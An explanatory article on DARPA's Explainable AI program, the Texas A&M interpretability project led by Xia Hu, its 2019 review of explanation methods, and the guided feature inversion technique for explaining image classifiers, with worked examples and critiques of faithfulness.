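# Interpretable machine learning at Texas A&amp;M under DARPA's Explainable AI program

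## The DARPA program and the Texas A&M project

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that explores new technologies. It began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. It aimed to make machine learning systems, which learn rules from examples, explain their outputs to users. One of the teams DARPA funded was at Texas A&M University, led by the computer scientist Xia Hu. The team wrote a review of explanation methods, invented a technique for explaining image classifiers, and built a fake news detector that shows users the evidence behind its decisions.

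### Why deep neural networks are hard to understand

The models that most needed explaining were deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of learned numerical operations to reach a prediction. A typical layer multiplies a list of input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, adds a list of constants, b, and applies a simple non-linear function, f, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The result, f(Wx + b), becomes the input to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to W and b to reduce the errors on the training examples.

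Anyone who has the model can print every weight in it. But training selects only for accurate predictions, so a given weight need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. The evidence for "cat" may be spread across thousands of weights, each of which also helps recognise dogs and sofas.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), contrasts machine learning with early AI systems, which reasoned in logical steps over symbols that a person could more or less read. A printout of the steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. But these systems cost too much to build and failed under real-world conditions, so machine learning displaced them.

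The usual deep neural network for images at the time was the convolutional network. Its layers produce channels, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the program's manager, gives the standard description, in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units in the next to more complex structures, and units near the end to abstract concepts. This is roughly right but slightly oversimplified. A person can often guess what an early channel detects, such as a diagonal edge, but guesses about late channels are much less reliable because each one combines a great many earlier channels.

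In a 2019 profile by Texas A&M Engineering, Hu said that people do not know why deep learning works or fails, "and that makes it hard to improve."

In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model made a prediction or how the model works in general. For images, it is often a saliency map, an image-sized grid of scores for each pixel's estimated importance to the prediction. Users can overlay the map on the image as a heat map to quickly see which region supposedly mattered.

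Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not the explanation looks sensible to people. Suppose a network labels photographs "boat" because they contain water. A saliency map that highlighted the hull would satisfy nearly everyone who looked at it, but it would be wrong. Nobody can tell just by looking whether a convincing explanation has any faithfulness at all.

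### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call on August 10, 2016. It wanted explanations for end users who relied on a system in their work, rather than for engineers debugging the model. Such a user might be an intelligence analyst deciding whether a data-mining system's recommendation is worth pursuing, or a test operator deciding which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle. DARPA wanted these users to understand individual decisions, know the system's general strengths and weaknesses, have some idea of how it would behave in future, and perhaps correct its mistakes.

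*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account by Gunning, the program's manager, and Aha, the head of its evaluation team, describes eleven developer teams, each building a complete system that combined a more understandable model with an interface to present its explanations. DARPA wanted each team to build both parts because it thought breakthroughs would come from the right combination of machine learning and interface design. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of what makes an explanation satisfying to a person and how to measure whether it helped them. The developer teams had eighteen months to demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. The Naval Research Laboratory was then to run thirty months of government evaluations.

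The problems fell into two areas that matched the two imagined users. Data analytics meant classifying events of interest in large mixed collections of text, images and video. Classification algorithms raise false alarms that an analyst has to filter out, and their accuracy can fall as the data change. Autonomy meant explaining the decisions of simulated vehicles and other agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Three teams worked on both areas, three on autonomy alone, and the other five, including Texas A&M, on data analytics alone.

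DARPA suggested three strategies for making models explainable, while leaving teams free to mix them or propose something else.

Deep explanation keeps the deep neural network but changes its design or training to make its internal features easier to understand, or adds components that generate explanations. One idea in the call was to adapt image-captioning methods by training a second network to produce the explanation. For example, if the classifier labels a photograph "downy woodpecker", the second network would generate a sentence about black and white plumage and a red spot on the crown.

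To build an interpretable model, the developer trains a more structured model from the start instead of an opaque network. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a program learns from data. A person can read the same rules that the computer applies.

Model induction treats the existing model as a black box. The explainer feeds it inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler model that approximates its behavior. The call cited 2016 work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin as a demonstration. The approach is attractive because it can in principle be applied to almost any existing model.

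These strategies differ in their risk of producing unfaithful explanations. A rule list carries no such risk because it is both the model and the explanation. A network that writes captions may correctly mention a bird's red spot even if the classifier never used the spot. An induced model may agree with the original on every case tested and still differ on the next one. DARPA was not strict about faithfulness in 2016. Its call even suggested techniques that would "rationalize" (DARPA's quotation marks) plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The measures of explanation effectiveness that Gunning and Aha list concern the user: satisfaction, ability to predict the system, performance on the task, and appropriate trust. Testing whether users can predict the system catches some unfaithful explanations, but only indirectly.

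DARPA's reason for not using rule lists everywhere was accuracy. In its call, DARPA asserted "an inherent tension" between how well a model predicts and how well people can understand it, with deep learning at one end and decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) at the other. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had softened this, writing that there "seems to be" a tension. Gunning's slides and the 2019 article both illustrate it with a chart of learning techniques labeled notional, meaning that nobody measured the positions of the points. As a rule of thumb for images and free text, the tension was hard to dispute at the time, but it was still an assumption, and the Texas A&M project started from it.

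### The Texas A&M project

The university announced the project in July 2017. Nira reports in *U.S. Defense Department Funding $1.6 Million Algorithm Study At Texas A&M* that it was to run for four years on $1.6 million. (Nira also counts 13 DARPA-funded studies, but DARPA's lists show 12 teams.) Hu, then an assistant professor of computer science, was the principal investigator. Eric Ragan, an assistant professor of visualisation at Texas A&M, was to handle the user-facing side. Shuiwang Ji, a deep learning specialist at Washington State University, was also on the team. Gunning's slides also list Ragan on another team in the program, led by the University of Texas at Dallas.

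The fake news paper, *XFake* (2019), acknowledges "DARPA grant N66001-17-2-4031", but the award was almost certainly a cooperative agreement. DARPA had stated in the call that it would award no grants, only procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and a flexible category called other transactions. The award number also points to a cooperative agreement. Under the Defense Department's numbering rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations sets out under *Must DoD Components assign numbers uniformly to awards?* (2010), the ninth character gives the type of award: 1 for a grant, 2 for a cooperative agreement and 3 for anything else outside ordinary procurement. In this number, the ninth character is the 2 after "17". A cooperative agreement differs from a grant mainly in that the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. That fits this program, in which DARPA wanted monthly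 technical reports and told teams to expect at least one site visit a year. Academics call most federal research money a grant, and *XFake* uses the word in the same loose way.

The project's main title, "Transforming Deep Learning to Harness the Interpretability of Shallow Models", summarized its plan. A shallow model is a simple one, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a set of decision trees. Hu's team proposed to let a deep neural network make the predictions and a shallow model explain them. The two would be connected by mimic learning, which means training the shallow model to reproduce the network's outputs. If DARPA was right about the tension between accuracy and understanding, this was a way to have both. Of the three strategies, it is closest to model induction and has the same weakness, because the explanations depend on how well the shallow model imitates the network.

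The project also included a pattern-generation module that searched the raw data for informative patterns, which the team hoped would improve both the explanations and the predictions. Ragan, who worked on the display, told Nira that the team would first try simple designs like bar charts to show the most important information in a model, then move on to more detailed graphics.

Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that the Texas A&M system produced effective interpretations while its detection performance stayed competitive, but they gave no figures for either claim. They thanked the team leaders, including Hu, for contributing to the article, so the passage is probably the team's description of its own progress.

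What the team had to show by then is on the project's website, datamllab, which presents three demonstrators, each marked as still under refinement:

- The health text classifier sorts sentences from medical writing into medication, symptom or background, and displays the features and word patterns that dominated each decision.
- The image classifier comes with two kinds of explanation. Simple models (a linear model and a set of boosted decision trees) stand in for the deep network as a whole, and for a single prediction the system highlights the "super-pixels", small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, that carried the most weight.
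- The fake news detector covers news websites and social media, and backs its verdicts with several forms of evidence, from the weight of individual words to similar past examples.

The health demonstrator was the closest to the original announcement, which had named online health forums and a database of millions of images as the project's data. The announcement did not mention fake news, the subject of the demonstrator the team ended up testing with users.

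The site lists fourteen papers from 2017 to 2019, which cover a wider range of topics than the demonstrators. They include papers on explaining why a data point counts as an outlier, explaining product recommendations, interpreting the numerical codes that algorithms assign to members of a network, and using explanations to help detect adversarial attacks. The list also includes guided feature inversion, the team's method for explaining image predictions. A couple of the papers, including work on predicting links in social networks, have no obvious connection to explanation.

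Hu co-wrote all fourteen papers, and Ninghao Liu, a doctoral student in Hu's group, co-wrote ten. Ragan co-wrote one, on the fake news detector. DARPA had asked for models and interfaces to be developed together, but judging by these papers, most of the published work up to 2019 was on modelling.

### What the researchers did next

In April 2019 Hu won a faculty research award from J.P. Morgan to apply the same ideas to finance, where an analyst needs to know why a model has labelled a transaction as fraudulent. Hu later moved to Rice University in Houston. In April 2025 the computer science bibliography dblp listed Rice as Hu's affiliation and Texas A&M as a former one. Its newest entry for Hu was a co-written survey of data-centric AI, the study of how to improve models by improving their data.

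Xia Hu may have moved again since. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of dangerous capabilities in advanced models, lists a Xia Hu of Shanghai AI Laboratory as a corresponding author. But dblp has a disambiguation page for several researchers called Xia Hu, so the name alone is weak evidence that this is the one from Texas A&M.

Liu and Mengnan Du, another of Hu's doctoral students and the first author of the guided feature inversion paper, have turned to large language models. In 2025 they co-wrote a survey of sparse autoencoders, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name. Du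 has also co-written papers on using AI agents to work out what the units stand for (SAGE) and on using the units to interpret and steer how a model follows instructions (SAIF). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites both papers.

In 2017, Hu's team planned to train a simple stand-in for the model and inspect that. Du and Liu now study the inside of the model itself, but faithfulness is still a concern. The October survey cites a paper titled "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers" (transformers are the type of network behind today's language models). If a network with random weights scores as well as a trained one, a good score is no evidence that the explanations describe anything the trained network learned.

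## The 2019 review and its two distinctions

In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2020) surveyed methods for explaining models and sorted them by two distinctions, intrinsic versus post-hoc and global versus local. They posted a preprint in 2018. The final version went online in December 2019 and appeared in the January 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in general.

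The magazine version of the review credits the same DARPA award as the fake news paper, along with two grants from the National Science Foundation, so the review belongs to the project. However, the project's website doesn't list it among its papers, and the preprint has no acknowledgements.

### Two distinctions, four combinations

Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability differ in timing. A developer can build interpretability into the model's structure, as with a small decision tree, or leave the model opaque and produce explanations afterwards with a separate procedure. Du and colleagues see a trade-off in which an intrinsic model gives undistorted explanations but may predict less accurately, while a post-hoc method preserves accuracy but only approximates what the model does.

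A global explanation covers how the model works as a whole, and a local one covers a single prediction. Du and colleagues match these to trust in a model and trust in a prediction. A bank's regulator would mostly care about the model, while someone whose mortgage application the bank has rejected wants to know about the prediction.

The distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations. The review uses a rejected mortgage application as an example late on, and it works for all four:

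| | Global: how does the model decide in general? | Local: why did it reject this applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | A small decision tree | Attention weights over the applicant's records |
| **Post-hoc** | Permutation importance or activation maximisation | A linear approximation around this applicant |

### A mortgage model explained four ways

A decision tree for mortgages might test whether debt payments exceed 45% of income, then whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years, and approve or reject the application based on the results. The developer keeps the tree readable by adding constraints. Sparsity limits how many features the model uses. Monotonicity lets a feature move the decision in only one direction, so that a higher income can never turn an approval into a rejection. Pruning replaces branches of the tree with a single decision.

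The developer can also extract the tree from a deep neural network by mimic learning, which trains the tree on the network's answers instead of records of who repaid. Du and colleagues classify extracted trees as intrinsically interpretable, which fits poorly with their own definition of post-hoc methods as those that create a second model to explain an existing one. The right category depends on how the bank uses the tree. If the tree makes the decisions, it is its own explanation, but if the network still makes them, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about the network.

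An attention layer can provide an intrinsic local explanation. Suppose the model takes the applicant's payment history as a sequence of entries. The layer gives each entry a score s, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the entries. The weight of entry i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all entries, so three entries with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the highest-scoring entry is a missed payment, the bank can show the applicant that it received about two thirds of the weight. Du and colleagues call this explanation intrinsic because the weights are part of the model's own computation.

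Permutation importance is a post-hoc, global method that measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one feature's values among the test cases. For example, a model that approves anyone earning at least $50,000 might be tested on four past applicants who earned $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $70,000. If the right decisions were to reject the first two and approve the last two, the model gets all four right. If shuffling then changes their incomes to $60,000, $40,000, $30,000 and $70,000, the model wrongly approves the first applicant and wrongly rejects the third. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so income has an importance of 50 percentage points. Shuffling the applicants' ages changes nothing, because the model ignores age.

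Du and colleagues say this method works on nearly any model with meaningful features and doesn't require putting the features on a common scale. They list no disadvantages, but the method has a weakness when features are correlated. If a model uses both income and savings, shuffling income alone produces unlikely combinations, such as millions in savings with no income. The score then partly reflects how the model treats unrealistic applicants.

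Activation maximisation is also global, but it looks inside a deep neural network. It searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit:

x* = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − R(x) ]

Here f(x) is the unit's activation for input x, and R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unrealistic. The search starts from random values, calculates which small change to each value would raise the total, makes those changes, and repeats. On the approval unit of a mortgage network, it would construct an applicant with a very high approval score. Without the penalty, that applicant might have a negative age and an income of ten billion dollars.

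The penalty matters just as much for images. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) tried three versions of the search on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified every image with full certainty, but the images looked sharp and realistic only when the search used a model of what real digits look like. So a researcher can't use the network's confidence to judge whether an image is an artefact. Even a realistic image may show only part of what a unit responds to. Du and colleagues point out that a unit that detects human faces may also respond to animal faces.

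The post-hoc local method in the table is of the kind that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 under the name LIME. Say the network gives an applicant with an income of $42,000 and a debt ratio of 48% a 0.30 chance of approval. The explainer generates thousands of slightly different applicants, runs them through the network, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It might find:

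approval ≈ 0.30 + 0.01 × (income in thousands − 42) − 0.02 × (debt ratio − 48)

Near this applicant, an extra $5,000 of income adds 5 percentage points to the probability, and cutting the debt ratio by 5 points adds 10. The formula stops working further away. At an income of $150,000, for example, it gives a probability of 1.38, above the maximum of 1.

Such explanations can also go wrong through simple mistakes. During work on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed the sign of every explanation. In the mortgage case, this error would mean telling people to earn less. The researchers now test their code on an artificial model whose correct explanation they already know.

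Du and colleagues also cover post-hoc local methods made specifically for deep neural networks, including their own guided feature inversion.

### Where the distinctions came from

Neither distinction was new. Du and colleagues credit the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability to Christoph Molnar's online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had divided the field into transparency (how does the model work?) and post-hoc explanations (what else can it tell me?). In 2017 Montavon and colleagues contrasted post-hoc interpretability with building interpretability directly into a model's structure, in nearly the same words as the review, and included a section called "From Global to Local Analysis". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* used the terms global and local model interpretability in 2018,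 the year of the review's preprint.

Du and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as intrinsically interpretable, but Lipton argued that none of them is, because interpretability depends on a model's size. One of Lipton's tests is whether a person could work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. A tree with five questions passes, but one with 5,000 branches fails, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow than the large tree. Lipton also noted that the path through a tree can stay short even when the tree is huge. People may therefore be able to see why a large tree rejected one applicant without understanding the whole tree, which in the review's terms is local interpretability without global interpretability.

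The review probably helped a bit to popularize the two distinctions, but the vocabulary was spreading without it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes both pairs as "widely adopted dichotomies", but later surveys give little sign that the review made them so. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) credits Molnar for local and global scope. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), by Gao, Meng and colleagues, refers readers to Molnar and three later surveys for a classification of post-hoc methods. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues including Du and Liu, cites a 2019 paper by Du, apparently this review, for the definition of explainability. Even a high citation count would be weak evidence, since people cite reviews for many reasons.

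### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Du and colleagues write that there are often trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability, much as DARPA had assumed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary and complains that every recent review implies it. Rudin's main claim is about structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

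Mortgage data are of that kind. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict credit default and then explain the model. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data. One that she helped build won a prize.

Rudin also criticizes DARPA's notional chart of the trade-off, questioning whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model. Interpretability can raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models led to larger gains because the team could find and fix problems in the data.

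Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. As evidence that these sets are large, Rudin points out that very different algorithms often score about the same. The argument is plausible for a table with twenty columns, but for photographs the set of accurate models could be enormous and still contain none that a person can understand.

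Measurements mostly show that interpretable models are only slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. That paper also has some evidence in favor of using a black box with post-hoc explanations, because adding them kept the black box's accuracy and lost little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

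Rudin is mostly right about mortgage models, so a bank should try the simple model first. For images and text, the review's statement was reasonable in 2020. Rudin's counterexample for images is a network that classifies birds about as accurately as an ordinary network by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from training images. But most of it is still a deep neural network, and only the comparisons at the end are readable.

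### Is attention an explanation?

The review presents attention weights as a way for users to see which parts of the input a model attends to, without warning that the weights might mislead. By the time the review appeared in print, Jain and Wallace had published experiments suggesting that attention weights often do mislead, but the review doesn't cite those experiments.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) summarises the two main findings. Attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the prediction changed when a word was deleted. When Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's weights, or searched for very different ones, the prediction usually stayed almost the same. If a model would reject an applicant whether it put the weight on a missed payment or on a grocery bill, telling the applicant that it put the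 weight on the missed payment explains very little about the rejection.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but not the conclusion drawn from the second, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each example without training a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

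Their most useful test was to replace all the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrain the model. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference, so those datasets were of little use for studying attention. Another test gave the trained model's weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the trained model's weights. It fell to 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions using different attention. So the original weights did carry information about which words mattered. On hospital records of anaemia patients, however, the deliberately different weights worked just as well as the originals.

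Bibal and colleagues later found that attention works better as an explanation in some tasks, particularly those involving grammar. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient explanations of large language models by deleting words. In 18 of 56 English set-ups, the explanations pointed away from the words that mattered, and most of these failures came from gradients. Attention is therefore not the only method that fails. But the review was wrong to treat it as safe because it is built into the model, since a number can be part of the computation without explaining much about why the model gave its answer.

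### The asthma rule

As an example of how interpretable models lead to new knowledge, Du and colleagues describe a rule-based model that predicts whether patients with pneumonia will die. One of its rules was that asthma lowers their risk of dying. They write that this "turns out to be true", because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and did better.

Lipton had used the same model, which Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, to illustrate a danger. If a hospital used it to decide who needs urgent care, the model would rank asthma patients as low risk, and the hospital would treat them less aggressively, withdrawing the extra care that had kept them alive.

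Both accounts agree on the facts, but Lipton's interpretation is better. The rule accurately describes past records but is wrong about asthma itself, because the extra care lowered the patients' risk. Ordinary testing would never reveal the problem, since test patients from the same hospitals had received the same care. A doctor who reads the rule can see at once that something is wrong, which is a stronger argument for interpretable models than knowledge discovery.

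### What the review asks of an explanation

Du and colleagues argue that an explanation method should be faithful to how the model works and describe the model's behaviour under normal conditions. A method can meet the first requirement but fail the second if, for example, it feeds a mortgage network absurd applicants. It may accurately report how the network responds to them without providing useful information about how it treats real ones. The review adds that researchers often neglect to test faithfulness and that finding a good way to measure it remains an open problem.

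Rudin doubts that post-hoc methods can ever be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explainer could imitate the model quite well with a rule based on race, which would wrongly indicate that the model uses race.

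The review's other proposals draw on social science and concern what people want from an explanation. People who ask why usually have a contrast in mind. A rejected applicant may want to know why a neighbour got a mortgage, or what would have to change for the bank to say yes. Du and colleagues suggest comparing how important each feature was in the two cases. The answer might be that the applicant's income is lower than the neighbour's, or that the bank would approve the loan if that income rose from x to y. They also want explanations to give only the main reasons, perhaps the top two, and to fit what users already believe. The format should suit the listener, so a layperson might get a spoken answer.

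Some of these wishes conflict with faithfulness. The review's example of a low-credibility explanation cites the applicant's marital status. If the bank's model does use marital status, the applicant most needs to hear that reason, but a system built to give two believable reasons could easily leave it out. *ICE* found essentially no correlation between how well explanations matched human judgement and how faithful they were to the three language models it checked.

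### The scheme applied to large language models

Surveys of large language models have kept both distinctions but rearranged them somewhat. Zhao and colleagues sort methods first by whether people train the model further for one task or only prompt it, and then into local and global. They count explanations in ordinary language as local. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classifies mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, as global explanation, but notes that researchers can often combine many local explanations into a global one.

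The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability has needed more revision than the review's other distinction. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most techniques for these models as post-hoc, and *GFGE* (2026) notes that hybrid methods can fit several categories at once. Gao and colleagues draw the distinction with a causal test, rather than by when interpretability is obtained, as the review did. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Sparse autoencoders, which Du and Liu now work on, count as post-hoc because they only approximate the model's internal activations. Attention weights are built into the model, but they fail the test when shuffling them doesn't change the prediction.

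The old worry about accuracy has also come back. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that represents its text in terms of human-readable concepts just before it chooses each word. The model uses a library of over 33,000 concepts, and its score for any word is an exact sum of contributions, including one from a remainder that the concepts don't cover. On average, it came within about 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

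Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models and found that the loss in performance from interpretability stayed small and constant as computing power grew a thousandfold. They work for Guide Labs, which makes the model, and nobody has yet tried the design at the scale of the strongest systems. Still, the result is much better than a reader of the review would have expected.

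## Guided feature inversion: explaining an image classifier's prediction

Guided feature inversion is a post-hoc, local method that produces a saliency map for a single prediction of a convolutional network. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* at the data-mining conference KDD in London. The method blurs most of an image and searches for the part that has to stay sharp for the network to respond much as it did to the original.

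### From inversion to a mask

Ordinary feature inversion works backwards from a network's inner numbers to an image. A researcher records the activations, the numbers the network computes at some inner layer for a photograph, and then searches for an image that produces the same numbers:

x* = argmin over z of [ ‖F(z) − F(x)‖² + R(z) ]

Here x is the photograph, z is a candidate image, F(x) is the list of activations for x at the chosen layer, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. R(z) penalises candidates that look unnatural. The search proceeds as in activation maximisation.

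Earlier researchers had found that inverting an early layer recovers almost every detail of the photograph, while inverting one of the last layers recovers only rough shapes. The network discards detail from layer to layer, so what remains in the late layers is presumably what classification requires. Du and colleagues invert the last pooling layer, which shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value in every small patch. They go no deeper because the fully connected layers that usually follow mix all positions together, which discards information about location.

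A saliency map that compares the photograph with its reconstruction pixel by pixel, using (x − x*)/x, is too noisy, because neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture can get very different scores. This noise is expected because the pooling layer in VGG-19, the 19-layer network used for most of the experiments, has only 25,088 activations for an image of 150,528 colour values. Many different images therefore match the activations about equally well, and the exact pixels of the one the search finds are partly accidental.

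Guided inversion takes away most of that freedom. The search no longer invents pixels and can only choose how much of each original pixel to keep:

kept = x·m + p·(1 − m)

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and p is a blurred copy of the photograph. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with the matching pixel from p. The finished mask is the saliency map.

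*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) had already used learned masks to blur parts of an image. The method, called Mask in later comparisons, searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, sharply lowers the network's score for a class.

### A mask made of channels

A mask for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 separate values. With so many values to adjust, Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search could lower the network's score without removing the object. One of their masks had swirls along the rim of a cup. Another produced sharp artefacts in the sky but left in place the pole it should have deleted. To address this, they learned a coarser mask, penalised roughness and shifted the mask slightly at random during the search.

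Du and colleagues instead build the mask out of the network's own channels:

m = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Aᵢ is the i-th channel of a late convolutional layer for this photograph, and wᵢ is a weight of zero or more. The method then rescales the weighted sum to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. In VGG-19 the layer has 512 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid, so the search adjusts 512 weights instead of 50,176 pixels. Late channels often respond to things such as faces or lamps, so a combination of them is much more likely to look like an object than like a swirl.

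In a made-up example, two 2 × 2 channels are A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, their weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]], and rescaling gives the mask [[1, 0], [0, 0.25]]. The top left corner stays sharp, and the bottom right is mostly blurred. If a pixel at the bottom right has brightness 200 in the photograph and 120 in the blurred copy, its new brightness is 200 × 0.25 + 120 × 0.75 = 140.

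Grad-CAM, a popular earlier method, also adds up late channels. It calculates each channel's weight directly, from how much the class score would change if the channel's values rose slightly. Guided feature inversion instead searches for its weights in two stages.

### The two stages

Stage one ignores the label and minimises

L₁(w) = ‖F(kept) − F(x)‖² + γ·Σwᵢ

The first term is small when the partly blurred image produces nearly the same activations at the pooling layer as the original. The second is the sum of the weights times a constant γ, set to 10 to favour masks made of a few channels. Every weight starts at 0.1. The search takes 10 steps and resets any negative weight to zero after each one.

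The penalty on the weights is weaker than it looks, because halving every weight halves the penalty but leaves the mask unchanged after rescaling. The penalty can still push small weights to zero before large ones, so it may work in practice.

Stage two starts from these weights and narrows the mask down to one class, c, by minimising

L₂(w) = −f_c(kept) + λ·f_c(removed) + δ·Σwᵢ

Here f_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and "removed" is the opposite blend, x·(1 − m) + p·m, with the highlighted part blurred and the rest sharp. The search is therefore meant to raise f_c for the kept image and lower it for the removed one. The constants λ and δ, both set to 1, weight the second and third terms. This stage takes 70 steps and halves the step size after every ten.

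The paper's best demonstration uses a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. VGG-19 labelled it African elephant with 95.3% confidence. After stage one, the mask covered both animals. Stage two separated them, highlighting mainly the head, ear and trunk for "elephant" and the striped body for "zebra", even though VGG-19 had given zebra a probability of only 0.2%.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, had used almost the same objective as stage two, but they trained a second network to produce the mask for any image in one pass. The 2018 work was new mainly in its mask made of channels and its label-free first stage.

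### How well it finds objects

The main test used about 48,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Du and colleagues kept the brightest part of each saliency map and drew the smallest box that contained it. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was more than half of their combined area.

| Method | Localisation error | Network explained |
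|---|---|---|
| Real-time saliency | 36.9% | GoogLeNet |
| Guided feature inversion | 38.2% | VGG-19 |
| Feedback networks | 38.7% | GoogLeNet |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | GoogLeNet |
| Plain gradients | 41.7% | GoogLeNet |
| Mask | 43.2% | GoogLeNet |
| The same central box for every image | 46.3% | none |

The KDD paper omits the feedback, excitation and central-box rows, which come from Dabkowski and Gal. With those rows included, guided feature inversion is still second, but only half a point ahead of the next method. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network, because the paper took the other methods' scores from earlier work on GoogLeNet. The choice of network could easily affect the comparison, since the error of Dabkowski and Gal's own method ranged from 36.7% to 39.8% across three networks.

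The choice of layer matters even more. Building the mask from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 gave the 38.2% result. The convolutional layer just before it gave 49.2%, the pooling layer just after it gave 43.7%, and an earlier pooling layer gave 54.0%. Two of the four layers did worse than a fixed box in the middle of the picture.

The pointing game tests whether the brightest point of the map falls on an object of the right class. The method scored 54.7% on 4,952 photographs, many of which show several kinds of object. Grad-CAM, which needs no search, scored 55.0%, plain gradients scored 53.1%, and always choosing the centre of the image scored 48.3%. One VGG-19 explanation took about 8 seconds on a graphics processor, whereas Real-time saliency can process more than a hundred images per second once its second network is trained.

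The paper also calls the method "quite robust" to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The only evidence is one photograph, which is weak support for the claim. It shows a trailer truck that the network classified as a "container ship" after the attack. When given the label "trailer truck", the method still located the truck, but a user who saw only the wrong label would have asked about "container ship". The attack also targeted the classifier, while the earlier work on fragile explanations that the paper cites attacked the explanations themselves.

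### Why finding the object is not enough

Localisation tests compare a saliency map with boxes that people drew, so they measure agreement with people. The "boat" network relies on water, so a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test, while a map of the hull would pass.

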